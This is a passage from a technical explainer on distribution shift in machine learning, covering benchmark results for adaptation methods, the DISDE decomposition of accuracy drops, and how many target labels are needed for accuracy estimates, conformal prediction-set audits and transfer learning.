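| Wheat heads in photographs (accuracy, %) | 50.5 | – | 49.3 | – |
| Molecules (average precision) | 28.3 | 20.4 | 27.5 | – |
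| Online comments (accuracy in worst group, %) | 66.6 | – | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Amazon reviews (accuracy at 10th percentile of users, %) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

Only the first two rows show clear gains. On the tissue slides, SwAV did best. It first trains the network to put altered copies of the same image into the same cluster, then uses the source labels. Noisy Student came second with 86.7%. On land use, Noisy Student came first with 37.8% and SwAV second with 36.3%. The gain on the online comments is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

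On the tissue slides, accuracy with the same labelled and unlabelled images ranged from 67.7% for simple pseudo-labelling to 91.4% for SwAV. FixMatch reached only 71.0%, although it was the best performer on images in RLSbench once its class proportions had been corrected. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch did poorly because it updates its pseudo-labels in every batch from the start of training, whereas Noisy Student waits until the network has learned the source task.

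Knowledge about the shift also entered through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each example. Augmentation raised accuracy on the tissue slides from 70.8% to 82.0% without using any target images. The alterations included random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining between hospitals. Choosing them relied on knowing that staining varies but does not determine whether tissue is a tumour. Noisy Student and SwAV build on the same knowledge. No comparable alterations were well established for text or molecules, and cropping a photograph of wheat can remove the objects the network has to find. Unlabelled data brought no clear gain on the text, molecule or wheat datasets.

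Access to target inputs did not guarantee success either. The wealth, wheat, molecule and review experiments all used target inputs and gained nothing. The camera-trap experiment used unlabelled images from other cameras, not from the target, which may be why nothing helped there.

To rule out faulty code, the researchers ran their methods on a popular older benchmark, in which a network learns from photographs and must recognise sketches. All but one feature-matching method beat the source-only network, so results on the older benchmark poorly predicted results on the newer ones. Using true labels raised accuracy on land use by 23.9 points, about eight times the gain from the best label-free method.

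### Splitting a drop in accuracy

A classifier's accuracy can drop because it receives harder inputs or because the labels for familiar inputs have changed, and the drop alone does not show which. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate these causes with a method called DISDE. It needs enough labelled target examples to evaluate the classifier, but fewer than it would take to train a new one.

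The label probabilities can only be compared at inputs that occur in both distributions. DISDE therefore uses a shared distribution of inputs, s(x), which is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An input is common under s(x) if it is common in both source and target. The weights that turn source or target examples into a sample from s(x) come from a classifier that tells source inputs from target inputs, as in covariate-shift weighting. Write R_P(x) for the classifier's error rate at x in the source and R_Q(x) for its error rate there in the target. The rise in error is the sum of three terms:

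- Σ [s(x) − p(x)] R_P(x), the effect of moving from source inputs to shared inputs.
- Σ s(x) [R_Q(x) − R_P(x)], the effect of the change in p(y|x) at shared inputs.
- Σ [q(x) − s(x)] R_Q(x), the effect of moving from shared inputs to target inputs.

Suppose age is the only input, and old people make up 20% of the source and 80% of the target. The shared distribution is then half young and half old.

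| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% |
| Share of shared distribution | 50% | 50% |
| Share of target | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate in source | 10% | 30% |
| Error rate in target | 20% | 40% |

The source error is 14% and the target error is 36%. On the shared input distribution, the error is 20% with the source error rates and 30% with the target error rates. The 22-point rise therefore splits into 6 points for the shift from source to shared inputs, 10 for the change in p(y|x), and 6 for the shift from shared to target inputs.

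The split depends partly on the choice of s(x). If the error rate had risen by 10 points for the young and 30 for the old, the middle term would be 20 points when averaged over the shared ages, 14 over the source's ages and 26 over the target's. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared distribution and report that their qualitative conclusions changed little.

Terms can also have opposite signs and cancel. In the label-shift version of the rapid test, the doctor's rule has a 20% error rate in both populations. DISDE would show the error rate rising 4.6 points because of the changed risks and falling 4.6 points because of the changed inputs. So unchanged accuracy is not evidence that p(y|x) has stayed the same.

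Cai and colleagues applied the method to land use in satellite images, where the domain-adversarial network had been no better than the source-only one. They used each network's features instead of the raw inputs. For the source-only network, most of the drop in accuracy came from changes in how common the features were. The domain-adversarial network lost less accuracy from these changes, as its designers intended, but much more from changes in the relation between features and labels, so it was no better overall. The theory of invariant representations predicts this effect.

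### Fixes that match the cause

The same researchers also set up cases in which the cause was known, using census data to predict whether people have a job. In one case, they left education out of the inputs, trained a classifier on data from West Virginia and tested it on data from Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a change in p(y|x), because people with the same recorded inputs typically had different levels of education in the two states. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

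In another case, the source contained nobody older than 25. Most of the drop in accuracy came from inputs that were rare or absent in the source, so weighting could not fix it. Training on data from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the source contained all ages but too many young people, weighting the existing examples was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Weighting uses no target labels for training, but the evidence that it was the right correction came from target labels.

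The researchers designed the shifts in these successful cases. The results show that the diagnosis can point to a useful remedy, but they don't show which causes are common.

### How often p(y|x) changes in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to five tabular datasets drawn from the American census and records of traffic accidents and taxi rides. Most of the shifts are between places, and some are between years. The researchers report that in 87.2% of the source-target pairs whose accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the fall. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the share of pairs whose fall was "primarily" due to such a change at 80%.

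The number of pairs behind these percentages is unclear. The paper gives 169 as both the number of possible pairs and the number with a fall of more than 8 points. Both cannot be right, because one of the natural pairs had a fall of only 6.4 points.

The paper examines seven pairs in detail. The last one is artificial, made by changing the mix of ages within California.

| Source and target | Outcome to predict | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to p(y|x) | R² between source and target accuracy |
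|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | High income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moved house | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Long taxi ride | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon | Severe accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
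| Younger to older Californians | High income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The falls and shares are for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The last column shows how well accuracy on the source predicts accuracy on the target, across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. Source accuracy predicts target accuracy well in the two pairs where changed inputs dominate, much less well in the others, and hardly at all for accidents in Oregon. Choosing a model by its source accuracy, as RLSbench and many practitioners do, is therefore least reliable when p(y|x) has changed.

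Since label shift also changes p(y|x), some of these pairs might be close enough to label shift for the standard correction to work. DISDE could test this by using the label instead of the input, which would separate the effects of new class proportions and changes within classes. The published percentages do not separate these two effects.

In the move from California to Puerto Rico, for example, the accuracy of XGBoost falls from 81.7% to 71.4% in the first version of the study. Of these 10.3 points, about 9.2 come from the change in p(y|x) and 1.1 from the change in inputs. The researchers then fitted models to labelled data from both places and looked for people about whom the models disagreed. These were mainly college graduates in fields such as business, finance, education and law. Such jobs depend on communication, so the researchers suspected that language was a missing input and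 added each person's English proficiency.

With that feature, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7% and the drop shrank to 2.1 points, while accuracy in California stayed almost the same. Much of the apparent change in p(y|x) had come from a variable missing from the data. The feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, where accuracy had fallen by 9.9 points, 65% of it due to a change in p(y|x). A remedy for one joint shift may therefore not help with another, even when the source and task are the same.

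Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing variables make such changes more common in tables than in images or text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to assign the label. The gains on tissue slides fit this explanation, since the tumour is visible in the image. But the failures on other image datasets show that a method can still fail with a complete input if it learns the wrong features.

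None of the 22 algorithms adapts to unlabelled target inputs. They include ordinary classifiers and robust methods, which protect against a range of possible targets, for instance by minimising the worst loss over all distributions close to the source. The tree-based methods were among the best on the target in six of the seven pairs, mainly because they were more accurate on the source. Their accuracy fell about as much as that of other methods. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a revised version of the study, concludes that the robust methods do no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and its settings matter more than the set of distributions chosen to protect against.

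### Tabular foundation models

Researchers have since applied pretraining to tables as well. TabPFN, a pretrained network, takes a labelled table and some new rows and predicts the new rows' labels without further training. *TabPFN* (2025), a statistical study of the model, reports that it sometimes beats specialised methods for prediction under covariate shift, although nobody had adapted it to that task. This fits Storkey's argument that an accurate model needs no importance weights under covariate shift.

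When p(y|x) changes, a better estimate of p(y|x) in the source data may not help. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compares TabPFN v2 with XGBoost on nine numerical datasets from the benchmark of Liu and colleagues and from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. The latter has 15 binary classification tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare. XGBoost was more accurate under both covariate shift and changes in p(y|x), but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. Nine datasets are too few to tell whether the lead was smaller because of the type of shift or because of other differences between the tasks.

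*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the robustness of these models as underexplored. Robustness is still uneven in the newer versions. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests TabPFN v2.5 and a similar model, TabICL v2, on 14 shifted datasets and grades the effects on accuracy from benign to catastrophic. Half of the datasets are images or text that another pretrained network first turns into columns of numbers.

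## How many target labels are needed, and what do they settle?

Researchers who run benchmarks already have the target labels, but someone with a new target has to collect them. How many they need depends on what is still unknown about the target. One label can be enough if only two opposite targets are possible. If the target could be anything, they need as many labels as they would to train a new classifier.

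### From one label to a whole new classifier

One target label is enough to distinguish Examples 7 and 8 of Ben-David and colleagues, because the two targets have different labels at every input and neither has any noise. With noise, more labels are needed. In the rapid-test example, the risk of illness after a negative test is 20% under covariate shift and 55.6% under label shift. Suppose the doctor confirms the diagnosis of 20 people who tested negative and concludes that label shift has occurred if at least 8 of them are ill. The doctor would wrongly conclude this 3.2% of the time under covariate shift, and would miss label shift 5.2% of the time when it had occurred. But 20 labels are enough only if these two shifts are the only possibilities, because 20 labels could not reliably distinguish a risk of 20% from one of 30%.

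Under a factorizable joint shift, the missing quantity is the share of each class. A random sample of n labelled people gives the share of ill people, π, with a standard error of

√(π(1 − π)/n)

If 72.2% are ill, the standard error of the estimated share is 4.5 percentage points with 100 labels and 2.2 with 400. The doctor should treat everyone if the share is above 80.9%. With 400 labels, 72.2% is almost four standard errors below that threshold, so treating only positives is a safe choice.

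The same labels can also test the factorizable assumption, which an official figure for π cannot do. The assumption requires the odds of illness to change by the same factor after a positive test as after a negative one, but with the new strain they rose by different factors. If the doctor knows the source risks exactly, the logarithms of the two factors estimated from 600 random labels would differ by about four standard errors.

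Measuring a classifier's accuracy requires no assumption about the shift, only a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the accuracy in a sample of n differs from the true accuracy by t or more to 2 exp(−2nt²). For an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689/0.005 = 737.8

and 738 labels are enough. The inequality is cautious because it holds for every possible accuracy. If the accuracy is near 80%, the usual normal approximation gives about 246 labels.

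The same sample can also be used to compare many classifiers. Measuring 100 of them to within 5 points, all at once and with 95% confidence, raises the number of labels needed to 1,659, because the 2 in the logarithm becomes 200. Anyone who also trains on target labels needs a separate set for the measurement.

If p(y|x) may have changed in any way, every input value needs its own target labels. Estimating the risk given one test result with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points takes 100 labels. Estimating it separately for each of two test results takes 200, and for each of 1,000 combinations of symptoms, 100,000. Source labels do not reduce these numbers, because no assumption relates them to the target.

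Restricting the class of classifiers reduces how many target labels are needed, but it still takes as many as ordinary learning with no source data. Let d be the VC dimension of the class and ε the permitted excess error over its best classifier. According to *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020), the number of target labels grows in proportion to d/ε if the labels have little noise and to d/ε² in the noisiest case. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 1,000 and 100,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

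### Prediction sets without target labels

A practitioner may want a reliable list of plausible labels for each input, which is more than an accuracy figure but less than a new classifier. Choi's conformal prediction sets were meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time on average. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, ask for 90% coverage within every class, so that good results on common classes cannot hide failures on rare ones.

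Their sets use a fixed score s(x, c), which is high when class c looks implausible for input x. The set for x contains every class whose score is at most that class's threshold. The smallest valid threshold for a class is the 90th percentile of its scores among target examples of that class. Source labels and target inputs do not determine this percentile under a joint shift.

The proof compares two targets with the same inputs. In the rapid-test version, 30% of people in both targets test negative, and another 10% are ill and test positive. Nobody who tests negative is ill in the first target, while everyone who tests negative is ill in the second. In the second target, therefore, 40% of people are ill, and three-quarters of those who are ill test negative.

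A method without target labels must produce the same sets for both targets. To cover 90% of the ill in the second target, it must include "ill" in the sets of at least (0.75 − 0.1)/0.75, or 86.7%, of the people who test negative. These entries are unnecessary in the first target, where they enlarge the sets by an average of 0.3 × 0.867 = 0.26 labels per person. The argument also holds for methods that choose their sets at random.

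A method could guarantee coverage without target labels by listing every class for every input. The labels are needed to make the prediction sets small enough to be useful.

### The audit

Han and colleagues propose a target audit, which estimates each threshold from labelled target examples. With K classes, a permitted miss rate of α in each class and a permitted failure probability of δ for the whole audit, it treats each class as follows:

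1. Collect m labelled target examples of the class, compute each one's score for its true class, and sort the scores.
2. If (1 − α)^m is greater than δ/(2K), set the threshold to infinity, so that every set includes the class.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest k for which a binomial variable with m trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability no more than δ/(2K). Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

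The second step is necessary because even the highest score in a small sample may lie below the true 90th percentile. All m scores do so with probability 0.9^m. For 10 classes, 90% coverage and δ = 0.05, a finite threshold therefore requires

m ≥ ln(0.05/20) / ln(0.9) = 56.9

or 57 labels per class and 570 in total. With 60 classes, the minimum is 74 per class and 4,440 in total.

With probability at least 95%, all the thresholds then give at least 90% coverage, whatever the joint shift. But at the minimum sample size, each threshold is the highest score in its sample and covers 57/58, or 98.3%, of its class on average, so the prediction sets are larger than necessary. According to a formula in the paper, keeping every class's coverage between 90% and 95% takes 4,794 labels per class. That formula is loose, and a normal approximation suggests that fewer than 1,000 per class would be enough.

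Let ε now be the permitted error in each threshold. Han and colleagues prove that the total number of labels must grow in proportion to Kε⁻² log K and that the audit achieves this rate. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many labels. The factor K arises because each class has its own threshold, and the factor log K arises because all the thresholds must be accurate at once.

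To prove their lower bound, they arrange the classes in pairs. One class in each pair has slightly higher scores, but the learner does not know which. Estimating every threshold accurately would identify the higher-scoring class in every pair. The chance of getting a given pair wrong falls exponentially with ε² times its number of labels, so keeping the chance of any error small across K/2 pairs requires on the order of ε⁻² log K labels per pair.

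The bound applies when the number of labels per class is fixed in advance, so it does not rule out savings from methods that choose labels as they go. The upper bound on the error in the thresholds also assumes that scores are not too sparse near the true percentile.

### What the audit bought in practice

Han and colleagues first tested how well thresholds from source labels carry over to target data. The table shows coverage with one threshold for all classes and then with a separate threshold for each class. The goal was 90% coverage. The first two rows come from NTU-60, a collection of skeleton recordings of 60 human actions, and the last three use CLIP to classify pictures.

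| Shift | Average coverage (%) | Weakest tenth of classes (%) | Weakest class (%) | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, new people | 88.1 → 88.1 | 73.5 → 81.0 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Actions, new camera view | 92.4 → 92.8 | 82.6 → 89.7 | 80.3 → 87.5 | 4.17 → 5.21 |
| Actions, different sensor | 50.1 → 49.4 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Pictures with added noise | 83.8 → 82.4 | 56.4 → 70.6 | 38.7 → 66.9 | 2.56 → 3.61 |
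| Clip art to photographs | 98.1 → 97.4 | 81.5 → 89.3 | 19.2 → 86.4 | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2 → 94.5 | 86.9 → 78.0 | 45.6 → 61.7 | 4.88 → 13.93 |

On NTU-60 with new people, average coverage was close to the goal, but one action was covered only 69.9% of the time. Separate source thresholds raised this to 77.2%. With a different sensor, they made almost no difference. From sketches to photographs, they helped the weakest class but harmed the weakest tenth and nearly tripled the size of the sets. The source thresholds did not indicate which outcome to expect. Han and colleagues note that these results fit their theorem but do not prove it, since the failures do not show what kind of shift caused them.

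On NTU-60, thresholds set from target labels without the audit's safety margin needed about 42 labels per class, or roughly 2,500 in total, to overtake separate source thresholds in coverage. With 19 labels per class, the target thresholds reached 75.7% coverage in the weakest tenth of the actions, with 7.04 labels per prediction set. The separate source thresholds reached 79.3%, with 4.61 labels per set.

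The audit's guarantee required even larger sets. With 79 labels per class, they were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary target thresholds, and with 149 they were still 2.25 times as large. Someone with a few hundred labels and reason to expect a mild shift may therefore do better to use source thresholds and check them with the labels.

### When source labels reduce the number

Source labels can replace target labels if a classifier that does well on the source must also do well on the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure this with a transfer exponent, ρ. It is the smallest number for which some constant C satisfies

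(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C × (excess source error)

for every classifier in the class. With C = 1, a classifier with an excess source error of 1% has an excess target error of at most 1% if ρ is 1, but up to 10% if ρ is 2.

If labels are equally noisy in both distributions, n source labels help about as much as n^(1/ρ) target labels, ignoring constants. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) uses the same conversion.

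| Transfer exponent ρ | What 10,000 source labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 target labels |
| 2 | 100 target labels |
| 4 | 10 target labels |

For a threshold classifier, ρ is large if source inputs become rare near the correct cutoff, because few of them help to locate it. If source inputs are especially common there, ρ falls below 1 and a source label is more useful than a target label. Clean laboratory data can also be more useful than noisy field data.

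The exponent ρ affects which labels to buy. Suppose a source label costs $1 and a target label $20, there is little noise, and the permitted excess error is 1%. If ρ is 2, the learner needs about 100d target labels or 10,000d source labels, so buying target labels costs a fifth as much. If ρ is 1, about 100d source labels are enough, and they cost a twentieth as much as the target labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that doesn't require knowing ρ. It buys both kinds of label in growing batches and stops when either set is sufficient, at a total cost close to that of the cheaper option.

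An earlier exponent, from Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, describes only the inputs. Their exponent γ requires that, for every distance r and typical target input,

source probability within r ≥ C × r^γ × target probability within r

γ is 0 if every input is at most some fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source. It is infinite if some target inputs have no source inputs anywhere near them. With two measurements per input and a p(y|x) that changes at a limited rate between nearby inputs, n source labels help about as much as n^(4/(4 + γ)) target labels. If γ = 4, for example, 10,000 source labels help about as much as 100 target labels. Adding fewer than 100 target labels would then help little, while adding many more would clearly improve the classifier. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that even knowing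 p(x) and q(x) exactly cannot improve this rate, so unlimited unlabelled inputs cannot either.

*Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (Cai and Wei, 2019) allows p(y|x) to change as long as the more likely label at each input stays the same. Its example is a large set of answers from online workers and a small set from experts. The workers make more mistakes, but their majority answer is right wherever the experts are. Here the exponent describes how much closer to 50% the source probabilities are than the target ones. With an exponent of 2, two measurements per input and the same limit on how fast p(y|x) varies, 10,000 source labels are worth about 460 target labels.

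In the setting of Hanneke and Kpotufe's 2020 paper, a learner who knew which dataset was more useful could discard the other and still achieve the best possible rate. But *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) also identifies a strong regime, in which the source and target data contain complementary information and together allow much faster learning than either alone.

### When source labels mislead

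Cai and Wei's condition fails for the new strain because people who test negative are now slightly more likely to be ill than healthy. The best source rule therefore has a target error 2 points higher than treating everyone, and more source labels cannot remove this difference. Hanneke and Kpotufe's bound for such cases includes the difference as a separate term.

When the two datasets are pooled, the source labels can also outweigh the target labels. Suppose the doctor has records of 5,000 source patients who tested negative, 1,000 of whom were ill. If the doctor adds target patients and predicts the majority label, the prediction for a negative test stays "healthy" until the pool contains more than 75,000 target patients who tested negative. Cai and Wei say that when people do not know how best to combine the datasets, they most commonly ignore the difference between them.

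Hanneke and Kpotufe's main algorithm guards against this. It finds all classifiers whose error on the labelled target sample is statistically indistinguishable from the lowest, then picks the one with the lowest source error. The choice therefore depends mainly on source error when target labels are few, but enough of them will rule out a classifier that does well on the source and badly on the target. Smaller differences in target error take more labels to detect. For the 2-point difference in the example, 5,000 random target labels put the two rules only about two standard errors apart.

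Exponents that describe only the inputs don't protect against a change in how labels depend on inputs. Kpotufe and Martinet's procedure requests target labels only where source examples are sparse, and requests none if the source sample is large enough. That saves money under covariate shift. With the new strain, however, the test results have the same distribution in source and target, so γ is 0 and the procedure would have no basis for requesting a label.

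### A few labels and many unlabelled inputs

Prediction-powered inference offers a safer use of the source. It takes a classifier trained on any data, applies it to all the target inputs, and uses a random labelled sample to correct its mistakes. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, write the estimate in the form

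labelled estimate + ω × (estimate from all predictions − estimate from predictions on the labelled sample)

where ω controls how much the predictions count.

Suppose the doctor wants to estimate the share of ill people in the target and confirms the diagnoses of 100 people chosen from it at random. Of these, 66 are ill, but 75 tested positive, compared with 70% of the whole target, so the sample contains slightly too many likely cases. If the doctor predicts risk from the source, 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one, the average predicted risk is 65% in the sample and 62% in the whole target. With ω = 1, the estimate is 66 + (62 − 65) = 63%.

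If ω has its best value and unlabelled inputs far outnumber labelled ones, the variance is 1 − c² times that of the labelled estimate, where c is the correlation between predictions and labels. In the rapid-test example, 100 labels used this way give as precise an estimate as 147 labels alone under covariate shift, 131 under label shift and 118 with the new strain. The doctor does not have to know which shift has occurred, because ω can be estimated from the labelled sample. A poor classifier reduces the gain, but Zou and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the variance is never higher than with the labels alone. They apply the method to a classifier's true and false positive rates and to the area under its curve, a common summary of how well it ranks cases.

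The gains are modest here because a test with two results predicts illness only moderately well. A correlation of 0.9 would make 100 labels worth about 526. Zou and colleagues also point out that other estimators can be more precise but require harder derivations and a good model of the missing labels.

Source labels can be used directly to estimate target risk if part of the distribution has stayed the same. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) splits the joint distribution into a sequence of conditional distributions and assumes that source and target share some of them. Its estimator of target risk uses labelled data from both, and no other well-behaved estimator has a lower variance in large samples under the same assumption. It is also multiply robust, meaning that it still converges to the true risk under several combinations of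 errors in the quantities it relies on. If the joint shift leaves no part unchanged, the source labels do not improve such an estimate.

### Which examples to label

Prediction-powered inference in its basic form requires that the choice of which examples to label not depend on the input or the label. Labels from everyday practice rarely meet this condition. In the new-strain target, suppose doctors check the diagnosis of 90% of people who test positive and 10% of those who test negative. Of the people checked, 84% are ill, compared with 70% of everyone. Treating only those who test positive then appears to be 84% accurate, but its true accuracy is 68%.

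The weights that correct for doctors' choices in source data also work here, provided that confirmed and unconfirmed patients with the same test result have the same risk. But if doctors never confirm a negative test, no weighting can recover the risk among patients who test negative. Auditors should therefore sample at random, or record each example's probability of being selected.

Deliberately uneven sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. To decide between covariate shift and label shift, the doctor needed labels for 20 people who tested negative. Only 30% of the target tests are negative, so a random sample would need about 67 people to include that many.

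### Rare classes

Nobody knows an example's class before labelling it, so an auditor cannot choose to label exactly 57 examples of each class. If a class makes up 1% of the target, a random sample needs 5,700 labels to contain 57 examples of that class on average. Han and colleagues' formula for mixed samples gives 12,800 as the number of labels needed to guarantee a finite threshold with the stated confidence.

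They also simulated an audit with 345 classes, each with a quota of 91 labels. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, drawing 31,395 labels at random, enough for 91 per class, left 59% of the thresholds infinite on average. Every class reached its quota in at least 90% of simulations once the expected number of labels for the rarest class was 1.5 times the quota. At that ratio, filling the quota for the class that makes up 1% of the target would take about 8,550 random labels.

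Using the classifier to search for rare cases requires far fewer labels but can bias the threshold. Suppose the classifier flags 5% of the inputs, and these include 80% of the rare class. Then 16% of the flagged inputs belong to the class, and about 356 labels yield 57 examples. But the classifier gives the other 20% of the class a low probability of belonging to it, so they probably have the highest scores. If so, the 90th percentile of the class's scores lies among them, and a threshold based only on flagged examples would be too low. The audit therefore also has to sample some unflagged inputs and weight them to account for the different sampling rates.

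### Labels that go stale

Labels describe the target as it was when they were collected. If the target keeps changing, a larger sample may be less useful because it includes older labels. Suppose a clinic labels 100 random cases a month, the classifier is about 80% accurate, and its accuracy changes by at most one percentage point a month.

| Months of labels used | Standard error (points) | Largest error from drift (points) | Two standard errors plus drift |
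|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 8.3 |

Four months of labels give a better estimate than one month or a whole year. The 738 labels required by Hoeffding's inequality would take more than seven months to collect, and they would measure average accuracy over that period instead of current accuracy.

Old labels can help choose a classifier even when they no longer show how well it performs. Cai and Wei's model covers gradual changes in p(y|x), and under it old data still help with that choice if the more likely label at each input has not changed.

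A sudden change requires recent labels. With 100 random labels from the month after the new strain arrives, the rise in the doctor's error rate from 20% to 32% is about three standard errors.
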